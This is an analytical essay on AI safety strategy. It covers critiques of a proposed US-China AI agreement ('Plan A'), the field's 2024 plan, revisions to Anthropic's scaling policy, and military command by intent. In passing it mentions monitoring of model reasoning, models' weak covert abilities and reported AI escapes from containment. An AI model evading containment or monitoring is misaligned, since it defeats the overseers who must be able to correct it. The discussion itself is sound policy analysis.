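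Plan A also exempts the American government from half of the test, the question of whether every actor is following its incentives, even though all the other steps depend on that government. It predicts that the leading American AI companies will oppose the deal. One of those companies, Anthropic, has published two scenarios for 2028, in which it argues for keeping the United States ahead of China and credits controls on chip exports with holding Chinese developers back. Plan A describes in detail what could follow from a good decision in Washington, but explains much less about why anyone there would make it.

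### Would the governments agree, and keep agreeing?

The terms that would attract China could make the deal unacceptable to the United States. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* points out that Plan A gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. The Chinese government would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as a way of holding China down.

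China may not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique by a blogger, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else. Its leaders would have to conclude within a few years that only one of the most intrusive agreements in history could save them. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is falling behind always does. That is probably true, but both sides have to want a deal at the same time, and a shift that increases one side's interest is likely to reduce the other's. The deal looks much more plausible if both governments come to fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other.

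Even if they signed, they would have no agreed way to settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators think it is dangerous, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other on the phone, and eventually agree to ban it. The blogger objects that international agreements exist largely to replace this kind of contest with rules, and that few governments would let a rival cripple their economy without first knowing how the two would resolve an argument. Nuclear deterrence also relies on radar that clearly shows a missile launch, whereas the warning sign for AI might be a disagreement among experts.

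The author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and thought that even improvised bargaining would be safer than the present situation. That is a reason to prefer the plan to no deal, but governments would still have to accept the risk of improvising, and some might refuse to sign because of it.

### What inspectors can't see

Verification produces evidence, but someone still has to act on it. An official must decide whether missing chips are an accounting error or part of a secret project, and whether a company has shown that its new model is safe. The paper is more concerned about bad decisions by companies and governments than about secret projects. In the failure scenarios it describes, the monitoring often works, but regulators defer to the companies or approve a weak safety case because they want it to be right.

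The plan's main protection is to publish the research, so that independent scientists can find mistakes and people with no stake in a company can comment on its claims. Publication would make a bad decision harder to hide and give courts and voters evidence they could use, but it can't force a president to listen to the critics.

Inspectors could also miss misconduct by the governments that employ them. The blogger notes that if most AI runs in data centres where governments have physical access, officials could read almost anything people do with AI. The plan includes some private use, but nothing in it stops a government from removing that protection. The author answered that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have the best AI. The author added that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private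 use, and even without its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models. Those would be large concessions, because the authors had supported the ban partly to stop terrorists from using such models to design biological weapons.

### An algorithm that doesn't need a data centre

Plan A relies on counting chips, so it could fail if someone found an algorithm for building superintelligence with very few of them. In the online discussion of the plan, one reader argued that researchers will probably find such an algorithm if they can keep sharing ideas freely, and that governments should restrict AI research as they once restricted radar research. AI Futures Project replied that the plan already includes serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Another participant pointed out that if the American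 and Chinese governments both secretly learned of an efficient algorithm, either could use it without the other knowing.

For now, training a leading model without large data centres looks very hard. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across different locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. Plan A estimates that training one such model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. These figures are reassuring about present methods, but they are little help in judging the reader's worry that a new method would make them obsolete.

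Publishing research won't stop that method from appearing, since a company might still want to be first. A participant in the discussion reported that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, had accepted this on a podcast and said the plan would have to rely mainly on regulation. Another reader imagined a case in which an Indian company makes its AI "smoother" to use, and academics gradually notice that it has also become more intelligent. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom are busy with complaints about a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time the president hears about the new technique, rivals in several countries have copied it. The reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. That estimate is only a guess, but the scenario follows the plan's own approach and exposes a weakness in relying on regulation.

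### The case for a longer halt

Plan S, which the authors describe as a serious alternative, would stop all frontier AI progress for at least a few years and perhaps decades. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) prefers it. He expects people who use AI to help solve alignment to settle on wrong answers and continue, because few of them would accept that they should stop. He would still welcome an attempt at Plan A, since it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

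AI Futures Project's main objection to a halt is that it would probably break down within a decade or so, and the race would start again when the delay had achieved little. One reader suggested making the halt harder to reverse by destroying the most advanced chip factories and their equipment. The reader estimated that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate again. AI Futures Project conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But it worried that 100,000 hidden chips could be decisive in a world with almost no data centres, though they would matter little in a world full of them.

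Plan A instead adds enormous numbers of data centres during the delay. Tom Davidson, another critic, calls them "dry tinder", since a government that left the deal could use them to build superintelligence. The plan relies on the threat to destroy the chips to prevent this, but its authors have also invited someone to work out a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms.

The choice between the two plans depends mostly on how long a deal would last and how much safety researchers would learn from working with more capable AI. A halt is better if the deal would last and more capable systems would add more danger than knowledge. The paper tentatively argues that neither condition holds.

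People who don't expect superintelligence soon have little reason to choose either. The journalist Timothy B. Lee considered Plan A so implausible that he found it hard to know where to begin criticising it. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously, agrees that carrying it out would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050.

### A standard or a set of instructions?

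Kokotajlo has described Plan A as a floor. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining scheme for displaced workers, people can ask where it would lead and whether the result would be better than Plan A. For this purpose, the plan only needs enough detail to be compared with other proposals. Soares calls it the best concrete vision of a good future anyone has written, but doubts that it would work. Plan A's authors have invited people to write rival scenarios in similar detail, including an indefinite halt, a treaty to limit chips, a single international AI project, and a version in which the United States regulates at home first. They are considering cash prizes for useful follow-up research.

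Plan A comes closer than any other document to setting out who should do what, when and why, but most of the jobs belong to presidents, regulators and chipmakers rather than to the AI safety field. When one reader asked for a list of things that people with different resources could do, the authors pointed to a page about verification and said they might write about other actions later. A grant-maker following the plan would know to fund verification technology, but would get much less help choosing between other projects.

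The plan also depends on a long chain of events. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole plan would succeed about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Ryan Greenblatt, whose own Plans A to D match different responses to different levels of political will, thinks the chain is less fragile than it looks, because verification and openness would help a good deal even if governments did the rest badly. This seems right for verification, which would be useful for almost any agreement, but it doesn't hold for every part of the plan. If governments built the extra data centres and the deal then collapsed before they could destroy the chips, the world could be in more danger than if they had never started.

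Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to having this kind of plan at all and would rather muddle through. Mowshowitz replies that people who muddle through still need to know their next options. Plan A can help with that even if no one adopts it.

### Two partial plans

Other well-known documents cover fewer of the steps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, sets out how a developer could prevent misuse of its models and stop them from acting against people's intentions. The methods include training models under better supervision, restricting who can use dangerous capabilities, and monitoring models in case training fails. The paper concentrates on systems up to roughly the level of the best human experts, which is also where Plan A pauses. MIRI's governance research agenda, published a month later, is mainly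 about how governments could build an "off switch" for dangerous AI development and then enforce a halt. Many of its contributions are questions, such as what features the switch would need and how to win support for it.

| Step | Plan A | Google DeepMind's approach | MIRI's agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between governments | The US and China regulate jointly | Leaves this to others | Asks how to win support for a halt |
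| Verification and limits | Inspections, a capability ceiling and open research | Covers a developer's own models, not its rivals | Asks how to design the off switch and control chips |
| Safety research | Uses expert-level AI in sealed data centres | Main subject | Leaves most of this to others |
| Handover to more capable AI | Around 2040 | Leaves this open | Leaves this open |

Each document leaves out much of what the other covers, but combining them wouldn't produce a complete plan, because Google DeepMind's approach is for companies that keep building more capable systems, and MIRI wants governments to make those companies stop.

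## What happened to the field's informal plan of 2024?

Many AI safety researchers were already following a plan in 2024, though a much looser one than Plan A. One of them described it in *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The series is in effect an after-action review, in which the author compared what people had intended with what happened and asked why. The author had also helped write the original proposal for the company commitments at the centre of the plan. The author used "lost" to mean that a catastrophe had become both likely and beyond the field's control, and concluded that this had not happened.

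The first step of the plan was to buy time. Companies would promise in advance to pause if tests showed that their models had become dangerous. A less attractive alternative was for a careful company to get many months ahead of its rivals and use the lead to work on safety. The second step was to get useful work out of AI by building systems that could double or triple researchers' productivity and finding ways to control them. Researchers could improvise the control methods, as long as they worked on systems that capable. The third step was to use the AI systems' work to develop technical and policy solutions that would make superintelligence safe. This step received the least effort, and many people hoped to "wing it".

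The plan rested on four assumptions:

- Nobody could halt AI development soon, but there might be enough political will for commitments to pause once the danger was clear.
- People had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without help from AI.
- Researchers could get a lot of useful work from fairly weak AI systems, even if their methods would fail on stronger ones.
- Researchers could define the problems well enough for AI to work on them, even if AI was only good at tasks that were easy to specify or check.

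People acted on the plan by putting talent and money into Anthropic, building tests for dangerous capabilities, developing safety techniques for existing models, and exploring more ambitious research that AI systems might one day finish. The author thinks the community largely did what it had planned, so poor execution can't explain most of what followed.

### Whose plan was it?

One reader objected that this was "the Constellation Plan" and had never been the whole field's plan. Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley, California, where many AI safety groups work. The reader added that Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had put much of its effort into making sure people could pursue other plans.

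Nobody knows how much of the field followed the plan. In the comments on a related post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant guessed that about 60 percent of talent and funding had moved into testing models and developing commitments based on the tests. Another thought this was too high, because groups such as Redwood Research had worked on reducing the risk from misaligned AI instead. Participants also disagreed about how many of METR's staff had come from the field. Someone from the organisation said that only two or three employees had previously held full-time jobs in technical AI safety, while a critic recognised about half the staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. The two were counting different things, and estimates for the whole field also depend on what is counted.

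The author also wrote the series very quickly and knew by then which parts of the plan had failed. The series is good evidence of how one well-placed participant remembers the plan, but it can't show how many others shared it or whether they would have described it the same way in 2024. Funders' records and strategy documents from that year would be better evidence.

### What went wrong and what went better

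Under the original proposal for company commitments, developers would stop when tests found dangerous capabilities and continue when the worries proved overblown. The second part of *Have we already lost?* calls this unlikely to work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted much less strict policies than Anthropic's, many companies' policies didn't mention withdrawing a model, and xAI had plausibly already broken its own policy. Anthropic then loosened its policy.

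AI also progressed quickly, which left the field less time. In March 2025 METR published a graph showing that the length of the tasks AI systems could complete was growing exponentially, and the trend held or accelerated over the following year. By April 2026 the author could no longer rule out that coding would be almost completely automated by 2028.

Most of the ambitious technical research did not succeed. Researchers tried to understand in detail how models work internally and to build AI "scientists" that would not act as agents. But under the plan, they only had to develop these ideas far enough for AI systems to take over the research, so the lack of a breakthrough within two years is a smaller failure than it seems.

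Talent became concentrated in Anthropic because people followed the plan. Weighting people by skill, the author estimated that the company employed the largest share of the field's talent in 2024 and a clear majority by 2026. If Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or if profit and status distort its judgement, much of the field may make the same mistake. The author also wrote that the community no longer really existed independently of the company. One reader called this an exaggeration because there are many other AI safety organisations. Another thought it was plausible for technical work but false for governance and public opinion. Outside researchers do have a disadvantage, because many worrying behaviours appear only in large models that they may be unable to study.

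The last setback was the US administration that took office in 2025, which explicitly opposed "AI safety", reversed earlier measures and antagonised allies whose cooperation an international agreement would need. The author called the administration stupid and corrupt, and one reader replied that insults would make it harder to solve a national problem that needs support from both parties. Despite its hostility to the field, the administration ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 two months later.

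The third part of *Have we already lost?* gives reasons for optimism. Most people who work in AI don't want it to kill them, and the American public is sceptical of the technology, though mainly because of jobs and electricity use. Most of the government institutes and company safety teams from 2024 have survived. Faster progress has also made the dangers easier to see. For example, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could exploit software weaknesses. The author even found some hope in America's quarrels with Europe, which might make European governments more willing to resist a reckless American AI project. Readers doubted that Europe could do much, although one pointed out that Taiwan's chipmakers depend on Dutch equipment.

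Two of the reasons for optimism concern the plan itself. The first is that Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, which made it more plausible that a careful company could gain a lead. How much this helps depends on what Anthropic would do with a lead. The second is that improvised safety techniques had worked on more capable models than some people expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly, and their written reasoning remained useful for monitoring them. This second reason now looks weaker, given the escapes from containment that Bengio reported in September.

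### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the model for the commitments in the plan's first step, and its successive versions are more reliable evidence than people's memories. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each level required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards for a level weren't ready in time, the company would pause training or delay the model's release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

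| Subject | First version, September 2023 | Third version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause or delay whenever the required safeguards aren't ready | For the most capable models, delay as needed if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if it falls short of rivals that all have strong safeguards |
| Rivals | Their dangerous models are no excuse, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry but can't commit to following them alone |
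| Future safety levels | Define level 4 before training any level 3 model | No fixed list of safeguards; developers should make a strong argument that the risk is contained |
| Testing | Test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months, with a sixfold safety margin | Publish a report on overall risk every three to six months |

Many of the early changes concerned testing. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It also extended the three-month interval to six months because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their tests. A shared intent is supposed to allow such changes of method.

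The same revision also loosened the limit by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund contrast this with the much narrower emergency exception of 2023.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below, calling the requirement an unnecessary complication. When the company released Claude 4 Opus two months later, a freelance journalist argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that it might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. That month Anthropic also decided that its level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders, partly because few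 employees would be capable of stealing a model. Yet the opening of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The February 2026 rewrite removed that commitment. Anthropic made separate lists of what it would do regardless of its rivals and what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved protection against theft by hostile governments to the second list. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The company kept its existing safeguards and added public safety goals that it grades itself against. Its new risk reports also cover some models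 it uses only internally.

Later revisions tightened the policy in some places and loosened it in others. In April the company made clear that it might pause even when the policy didn't require it, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in its governance, the power to approve outside reviewers. In July it dropped its promise to show the full risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised instead to show them to at least 200 employees. It also rewrote its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, admitting that the old one had "proven difficult to operationalize".

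### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) published its own assessment with the rewrite. The policy had pushed the company to develop better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on the idea. But the company had expected clear thresholds that would persuade others to act, and it didn't get them. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had appeared.

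The company mainly argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. The company also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards without government help.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that a unilateral pause was never a core goal. The policies were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out rules that governments could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. By 2025 the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a strong incentive to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because the company might have to pause for years if they declared that it had. Karnofsky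 felt this pressure, but he doesn't think the staff made unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky also found that a commitment worked best when it was ambitious but achievable. Protecting models against "jailbreaks", tricks that get around their safeguards, required many departments to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. The security standard worked less well because employees disagreed about what it required, even though they had agreed to it and worked in one company with a chain of command. Some thought it required protection even against skilled colleagues with authorised access, and others thought it required much less.

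Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic, reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and benefited from letting them believe the promises were firm. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had once told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He later replied that he had been describing the policy's text, not guaranteeing that it would stay the same.

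The critics have the better case about the wording, since the first version plainly commits Anthropic to pausing. But it also let the board change the policy, so the commitment was always weaker than many people thought. Habryka and Mowshowitz both accept that openly dropping an unworkable commitment was better than quietly breaking it later. Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a training delay of at least six weeks, which may be too short to meet that test.

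Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to see it more positively because it was more honest and gave outsiders more information. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that admits high risk while justifying a release would attract much less attention. They think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if only collective action can solve the problem.

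### Four explanations

Habryka thinks the plan was wrong from the start. About three years earlier, the field had debated whether to urge governments to slow AI down directly or to build tests and commitments that might justify a slowdown later, and Habryka had favoured the direct approach. In the discussion of the rewrite, one participant who had disagreed with Habryka conceded that Habryka's view of the policies had "aged better". Karnofsky replied that governments had shown even less interest in an immediate slowdown. Habryka's case is strongest on security. By Habryka's account in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic employees dismissed repeated warnings that they couldn't protect models from state-backed hackers and would have to change the commitment before it applied. Those warnings show that the mistake was foreseeable. It is much harder to know whether a campaign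 for a slowdown would have done better, since the field never put most of its resources into one.

Neglect of the third step can't explain much of what had gone wrong by April 2026, because most of the damage was to the first step and the second was going better than expected. That neglect could still cause the next failure, because someone has to decide which of the AI systems' ideas are good. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed little with each other, so people may find it hard to "wing it" even with plenty of AI help.

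Perhaps events would have defeated any plan, but planners could have prepared better for them. Karnofsky recalls that people designed the policies when hopes for regulation were near their peak, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit and an American executive order on AI in 2023. Sam Bowman of Anthropic also admits that the company misjudged what the political environment would become. The change of government would have hurt any plan that needed Washington's help, but the election had a fixed date and an uncertain result, so planners could have prepared for either outcome. They could also have made the field less dependent on one company, whoever won.

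As the series describes it, the plan also had no signposts for when to reconsider it. Anthropic's thresholds were signposts of a kind, but they measured what models could do, not whether governments were likely to act. *Have we already lost?* describes recognising on election night in November 2024 that AI governance had moved to "hard mode". Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, and Anthropic published it a year later. According to one participant in the discussion, METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had also moved away from the original strategy by early 2025. People noticed that the first assumption was failing, but they responded separately and at different speeds. If the main funders and organisations had agreed in advance to review the plan after the election, they could have reconsidered it together more than a year before Anthropic's rewrite,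 though they might still have chosen to keep it.

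## How do armies command by intent rather than detailed orders?

People who followed the informal plan of 2024 noticed that one of its assumptions was failing, but they had no agreed way to respond. Armies face this problem in every war. Many deal with it by telling subordinates the purpose of an order, so that subordinates can still serve that purpose when the order stops making sense.

### From Prussia to ADP 6-0

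Command by intent began in Prussia, where it later became known as Auftragstaktik, or "mission tactics". The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory over the Prussians at Jena in 1806. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, a history based on German scholarship, dates its real start to December 1858. The new regent, Prince William, then ordered his generals to oppose premature interference in their subordinates' work, because it spoiled the subordinates' enjoyment of the service and stopped them learning independence. Breech-loading rifles soon added a more practical reason. They made dense columns too easy to kill, so units spread out and junior officers had to decide more for themselves. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander, liked to tell of a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling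 him that the king had promoted him so that he would know when to disobey.

Some Prussian officers, the "normal-tacticians", wanted binding standard procedures instead. They feared that a complicated attack would break down if each officer chose his own method. The army's 1888 field manual favored independence, but the argument continued into the next century. The critics had a point. By the Second World War, senior German officers were justifying operations they preferred by claiming to follow orders "to destroy the enemy", an intent so broad that it ruled out very little.

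The United States borrowed the idea twice. American officers studied the Prussian army after it defeated France in 1871, and regulations issued in 1905 directed commanders to stress the objective and leave the means open when they couldn't foresee the conditions. The habit had lapsed by the Vietnam War, when senior commanders circled over firefights in helicopters and gave detailed instructions to the company below. Soldiers called this practice the "Big Squad Leader in the Sky". According to Patterson's *Commander's Intent*, Lieutenant Colonel Huba Wass de Czege, who helped write a new Army field manual in the early 1980s, took the concept from the German doctrine of the day without having read the Americans who had imported it 80 years earlier.

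That manual, the U.S. Army's *Operations* (1982), told subordinates to "act independently within the context of an overall plan" but gave the commander's intent little prominence. According to *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026), a fuller definition of intent followed in 1993, and the term "mission command" entered Army doctrine in 2003. The Army then expanded the term to cover a philosophy, a staff function and the computer systems that supported them. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) explains that the 2019 edition cleared up the resulting confusion by bringing back "command and control" for the general activity. "Mission command" now means the Army's approach to command and control, which leaves as many decisions to subordinates as the situation allows.

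Newer doctrine doesn't seem to have replaced ADP 6-0. The Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence in June 2026, but *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (Stenson, 2026) reports that its staff and responsibilities moved to another command, whose general said the doctrine would persist. *How the Army Fights* (U.S. Army, 2026), published that October, is mainly about how to organise and use land forces against a strong enemy. In the same month, Berntsen and colleagues still treated ADP 6-0 as the doctrine in force. Officers may not always follow it, though. Before the 2019 edition appeared, General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, said the Army preached mission command but didn't necessarily practise it day to day, according to the U.S. Army.

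### The seven principles

ADP 6-0 lists seven principles of mission command. The first is competence, because a commander can leave the method only to people who know how to choose one. The second is mutual trust. Subordinates won't make decisions if they expect their commander to disown them when a reasonable decision turns out badly. Units also have to trust each other, because a unit that changes its plan needs neighbours who are willing to adjust to it.

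Shared understanding means that people see the situation and its problems in much the same way and describe them in the same professional language. They don't have to agree on a solution, which the Army considers less important than understanding what outcome to achieve. Soldiers build competence, trust and shared understanding through years of training and service together, so an organisation can't acquire these qualities by publishing a statement of intent.

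That statement is the commander's intent, which gives the purpose of an operation and the conditions that should exist at the end. It may add a few key tasks for the force as a whole, such as controlling a particular piece of ground. Commanders write it themselves and deliver it in person when they can. It should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. Commanders then use mission orders, the next principle, to tell each unit what result to achieve and why, but not how to achieve it.

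Disciplined initiative means following the plan while it suits the situation and acting on the intent when it no longer does. The U.S. Army requires soldiers to do this. Under risk acceptance, the last principle, commanders are expected to reduce the dangers they can and then act without waiting for perfect information. The Army distinguishes this from gambling, which means risking the force without a reasonable idea of the outcome. Under the Army's 1982 manual, a subordinate was supposed to get the commander's approval before gambling.

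### How it works in practice

Ulysses S. Grant's letters to William T. Sherman in the American Civil War show the first steps. On 4 April 1864 Grant explained that he wanted all the Union armies to work together. Sherman's part was to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston, push as far as he could into the enemy's interior and damage its war resources. Grant said he would leave Sherman free to choose how, but asked him to submit a plan of operations as early as he could.

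Sherman replied on 10 April with a specific plan. He restated the purpose in his own words and promised not to let side issues distract him from it. He also said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general, Nathaniel Banks. Soldiers call this briefing a plan back. It let Grant check that Sherman understood his own task and its place in the wider campaign, while Grant could still correct any mistake with another letter.

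Once an operation starts, subordinates follow the agreed plan until something makes it unsuitable, such as a new threat or an unexpected opportunity. They must then consider whether a different action would serve the higher commander's intent, and whether the benefit would outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. If they have time, they contact the commander and recommend a change. If they don't, or if communications have failed, they act and report as soon as they can. Subordinates who can't decide whether to ask first or seize a passing opportunity should act, provided they stay within the intent.

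The Army's favourite illustration is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their landing zones, where they were meant to shield troops arriving by sea. Small groups cut communications, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they could find, without waiting to regroup. The defenders sometimes thought they were facing ten times as many men. The story explains the idea well but is weak evidence that the method works, because the Army chose it to teach the doctrine.

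### Mission command still needs a plan

Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, argues that many officers have misread the history of command by intent. They take it to mean that commanders should state their intent, push decisions as far down as possible and do little planning. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, is famous for warning that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the enemy's main force. But he also wrote that abandoning a settled and well-devised plan for an unprepared one was always a serious matter. He thought planning should create good conditions for the people who act, and that the results of their actions should shape the next plan.

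The German crossing of the River Meuse at Sedan in May 1940 followed this pattern. Heinz Guderian's corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing before the campaign began. His chief of staff issued a detailed order, and one division's order included a schedule for its artillery and other fire. Three divisions attacked, but only the one in the centre broke through. Its commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pressed on that night without orders, as Guderian's intent encouraged him to do. This left his men in a narrow, exposed position with no tanks. When the French prepared to counterattack, Guderian hurried back to the river and had tanks rushed across. The tanks reached a vital ridge just before the French did. Kirchner's initiative would probably have ended in disaster if the corps hadn't planned the crossing, or if Guderian had been unable to coordinate a rescue.

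Israel's army learned a similar lesson from the Suez Crisis of 1956, when its brigades fought almost independently, with little more than mission orders and a statement of intent. Some did well, but the brigades failed to support each other and often fired on their own side. By the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli commanders had tightened coordination between brigades and divisions, and the results were far better. Commanders still had local freedom. One division improvised its way along the Sinai coast, while another carried out a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position. Israel also did better in 1967 because it destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the war.

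A mission order therefore fixes a good deal. It sets out:

- the mission, the commander's intent and the general concept of the operation
- which units come under which commander
- each unit's task, including who, what, when, where and why
- the resources and outside support available
- the few instructions that units need to avoid getting in each other's way

Command by intent involves more central direction than the "shared intent" some people want for AI safety, under which each group would choose its own part of the problem. In an army, the commander assigns the parts and the resources, and subordinates choose the method. Commanders also keep some decisions and remain responsible for everything their subordinates do.

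The Army calls for tighter control when several units have to act together within a short time, such as when breaking through defended obstacles, landing troops by air or crossing a river. A pursuit needs much less control, and too much synchronization could waste the opportunities it offers. The right level of control can change within one operation. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise timing, but the ground fighting afterwards needs a less detailed plan. The Army also advises commanders to consider risk, any legal or ethical ambiguity, and how well trained and trusted their subordinates are.

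Lythgoe objects to the last of these, arguing that commanders should give subordinates freedom because the situation is uncertain, and that trusting them less doesn't make it less uncertain. The Army's advice is easier to defend when a subordinate's mistake could destroy the whole force, but Lythgoe is right that distrust gives commanders a constant excuse to keep decisions to themselves. Lythgoe also warns that a shared intent becomes less useful over time. People form it around how they expect events to unfold, and as events diverge from that expectation, their actions stop fitting together unless they meet to refresh the intent. Lythgoe recommends that commanders repeatedly coordinate a plan, share it, let subordinates use their initiative and then learn from their reports.

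### An intent statement for AI safety

The statement below and the story that follows are the author's own construction, and no organisation has adopted them.

> The **purpose** is to keep people able to detect and correct dangerous behaviour in advanced AI before it causes irreversible harm. The **end state** is that, by the end of 2029, every frontier developer lets independent testers examine its models before release, publishes their findings and holds back any model that fails. The **limits** are that nobody may pursue this by helping one company or government dominate the others, by publishing details that make attacks easier, or by letting developers choose their own testers.

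Suppose a government has promised a law that will require independent tests of AI models from 2028. A policy group plans to help draft the inspectors' powers, and a testing laboratory plans to build the tests the inspectors will use. When the two brief each other on their plans, they find that the policy group has assumed inspectors need one week with each model, but the laboratory's tests take six weeks. The policy group changes its draft.

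Then the legislature rejects the bill. Neither group can carry out its plan, because there are no powers to draft and no inspectors to equip, but the purpose and end state still hold. The policy group starts asking banks, hospitals and government departments to buy only from developers that accept independent tests. The laboratory offers its tests directly to developers. One of them proposes a contract that would take up all the laboratory's staff for a year. The contract would bring in money and produce some useful tests, but the laboratory turns it down because the buyers the policy group is approaching would then have nobody to test the other developers' models.

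So far the statement has given both groups a reason to continue and helped them choose new work that fits together. The next three decisions are harder.

| Wording | What happens | The policy group's reading | The laboratory's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "publishes their findings" | Two developers will accept tests only if the results stay secret for a year | Refuse, because customers can't use secret results and the developers could still advertise that they had passed | Accept, because a test now and publication later are both progress |
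| "dominate the others" | The largest developer will back the scheme if it uses a costly procedure that small rivals can't afford | Allowed, because a commercial advantage isn't domination | Forbidden, because it could leave one company in charge of the market |
| "every frontier developer" | One developer refuses all outside tests | Concentrate on the one that refuses, because it may be the most dangerous | Concentrate on the willing ones, because more models will get tested |

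Better drafting could settle the disagreement over secrecy, for instance by setting a deadline for publication. The dispute over domination is harder to settle this way, because a definition that covered market share, technical standards and government contracts would be too long for a brief paragraph and would still miss some cases. The third disagreement is about priorities. The end state describes complete success, so it doesn't help the groups choose between two partial successes. An army commander would settle this by naming a main effort for the other units to support, and could name a different one if circumstances changed.

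Soldiers with these doubts could ask their commander what the intent meant, but the AI safety field has no commander. The Army's advice to act when in doubt wouldn't help either group, because it applies only to actions within the intent, and the two groups disagree about which actions those are.

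## What do experiments and after-action records show about command by intent?

The two AI safety groups in that story had no commander to tell them what their intent meant. Army officers have one, but experiments suggest they often misjudge what their commander wants.

### Do subordinates do what their commander expects?

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, tested this with two tank battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry battalion. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, adapted from a real training exercise, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. They thought the exercise was only practice in writing orders.

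Shattuck then presented two unexpected situations. In the first, the companies could not complete their missions but could still serve the battalion commander's wider objectives. In the second, they completed their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company commander to do, and the company commanders said what they would do. The battalion commanders then judged whether the answers matched.

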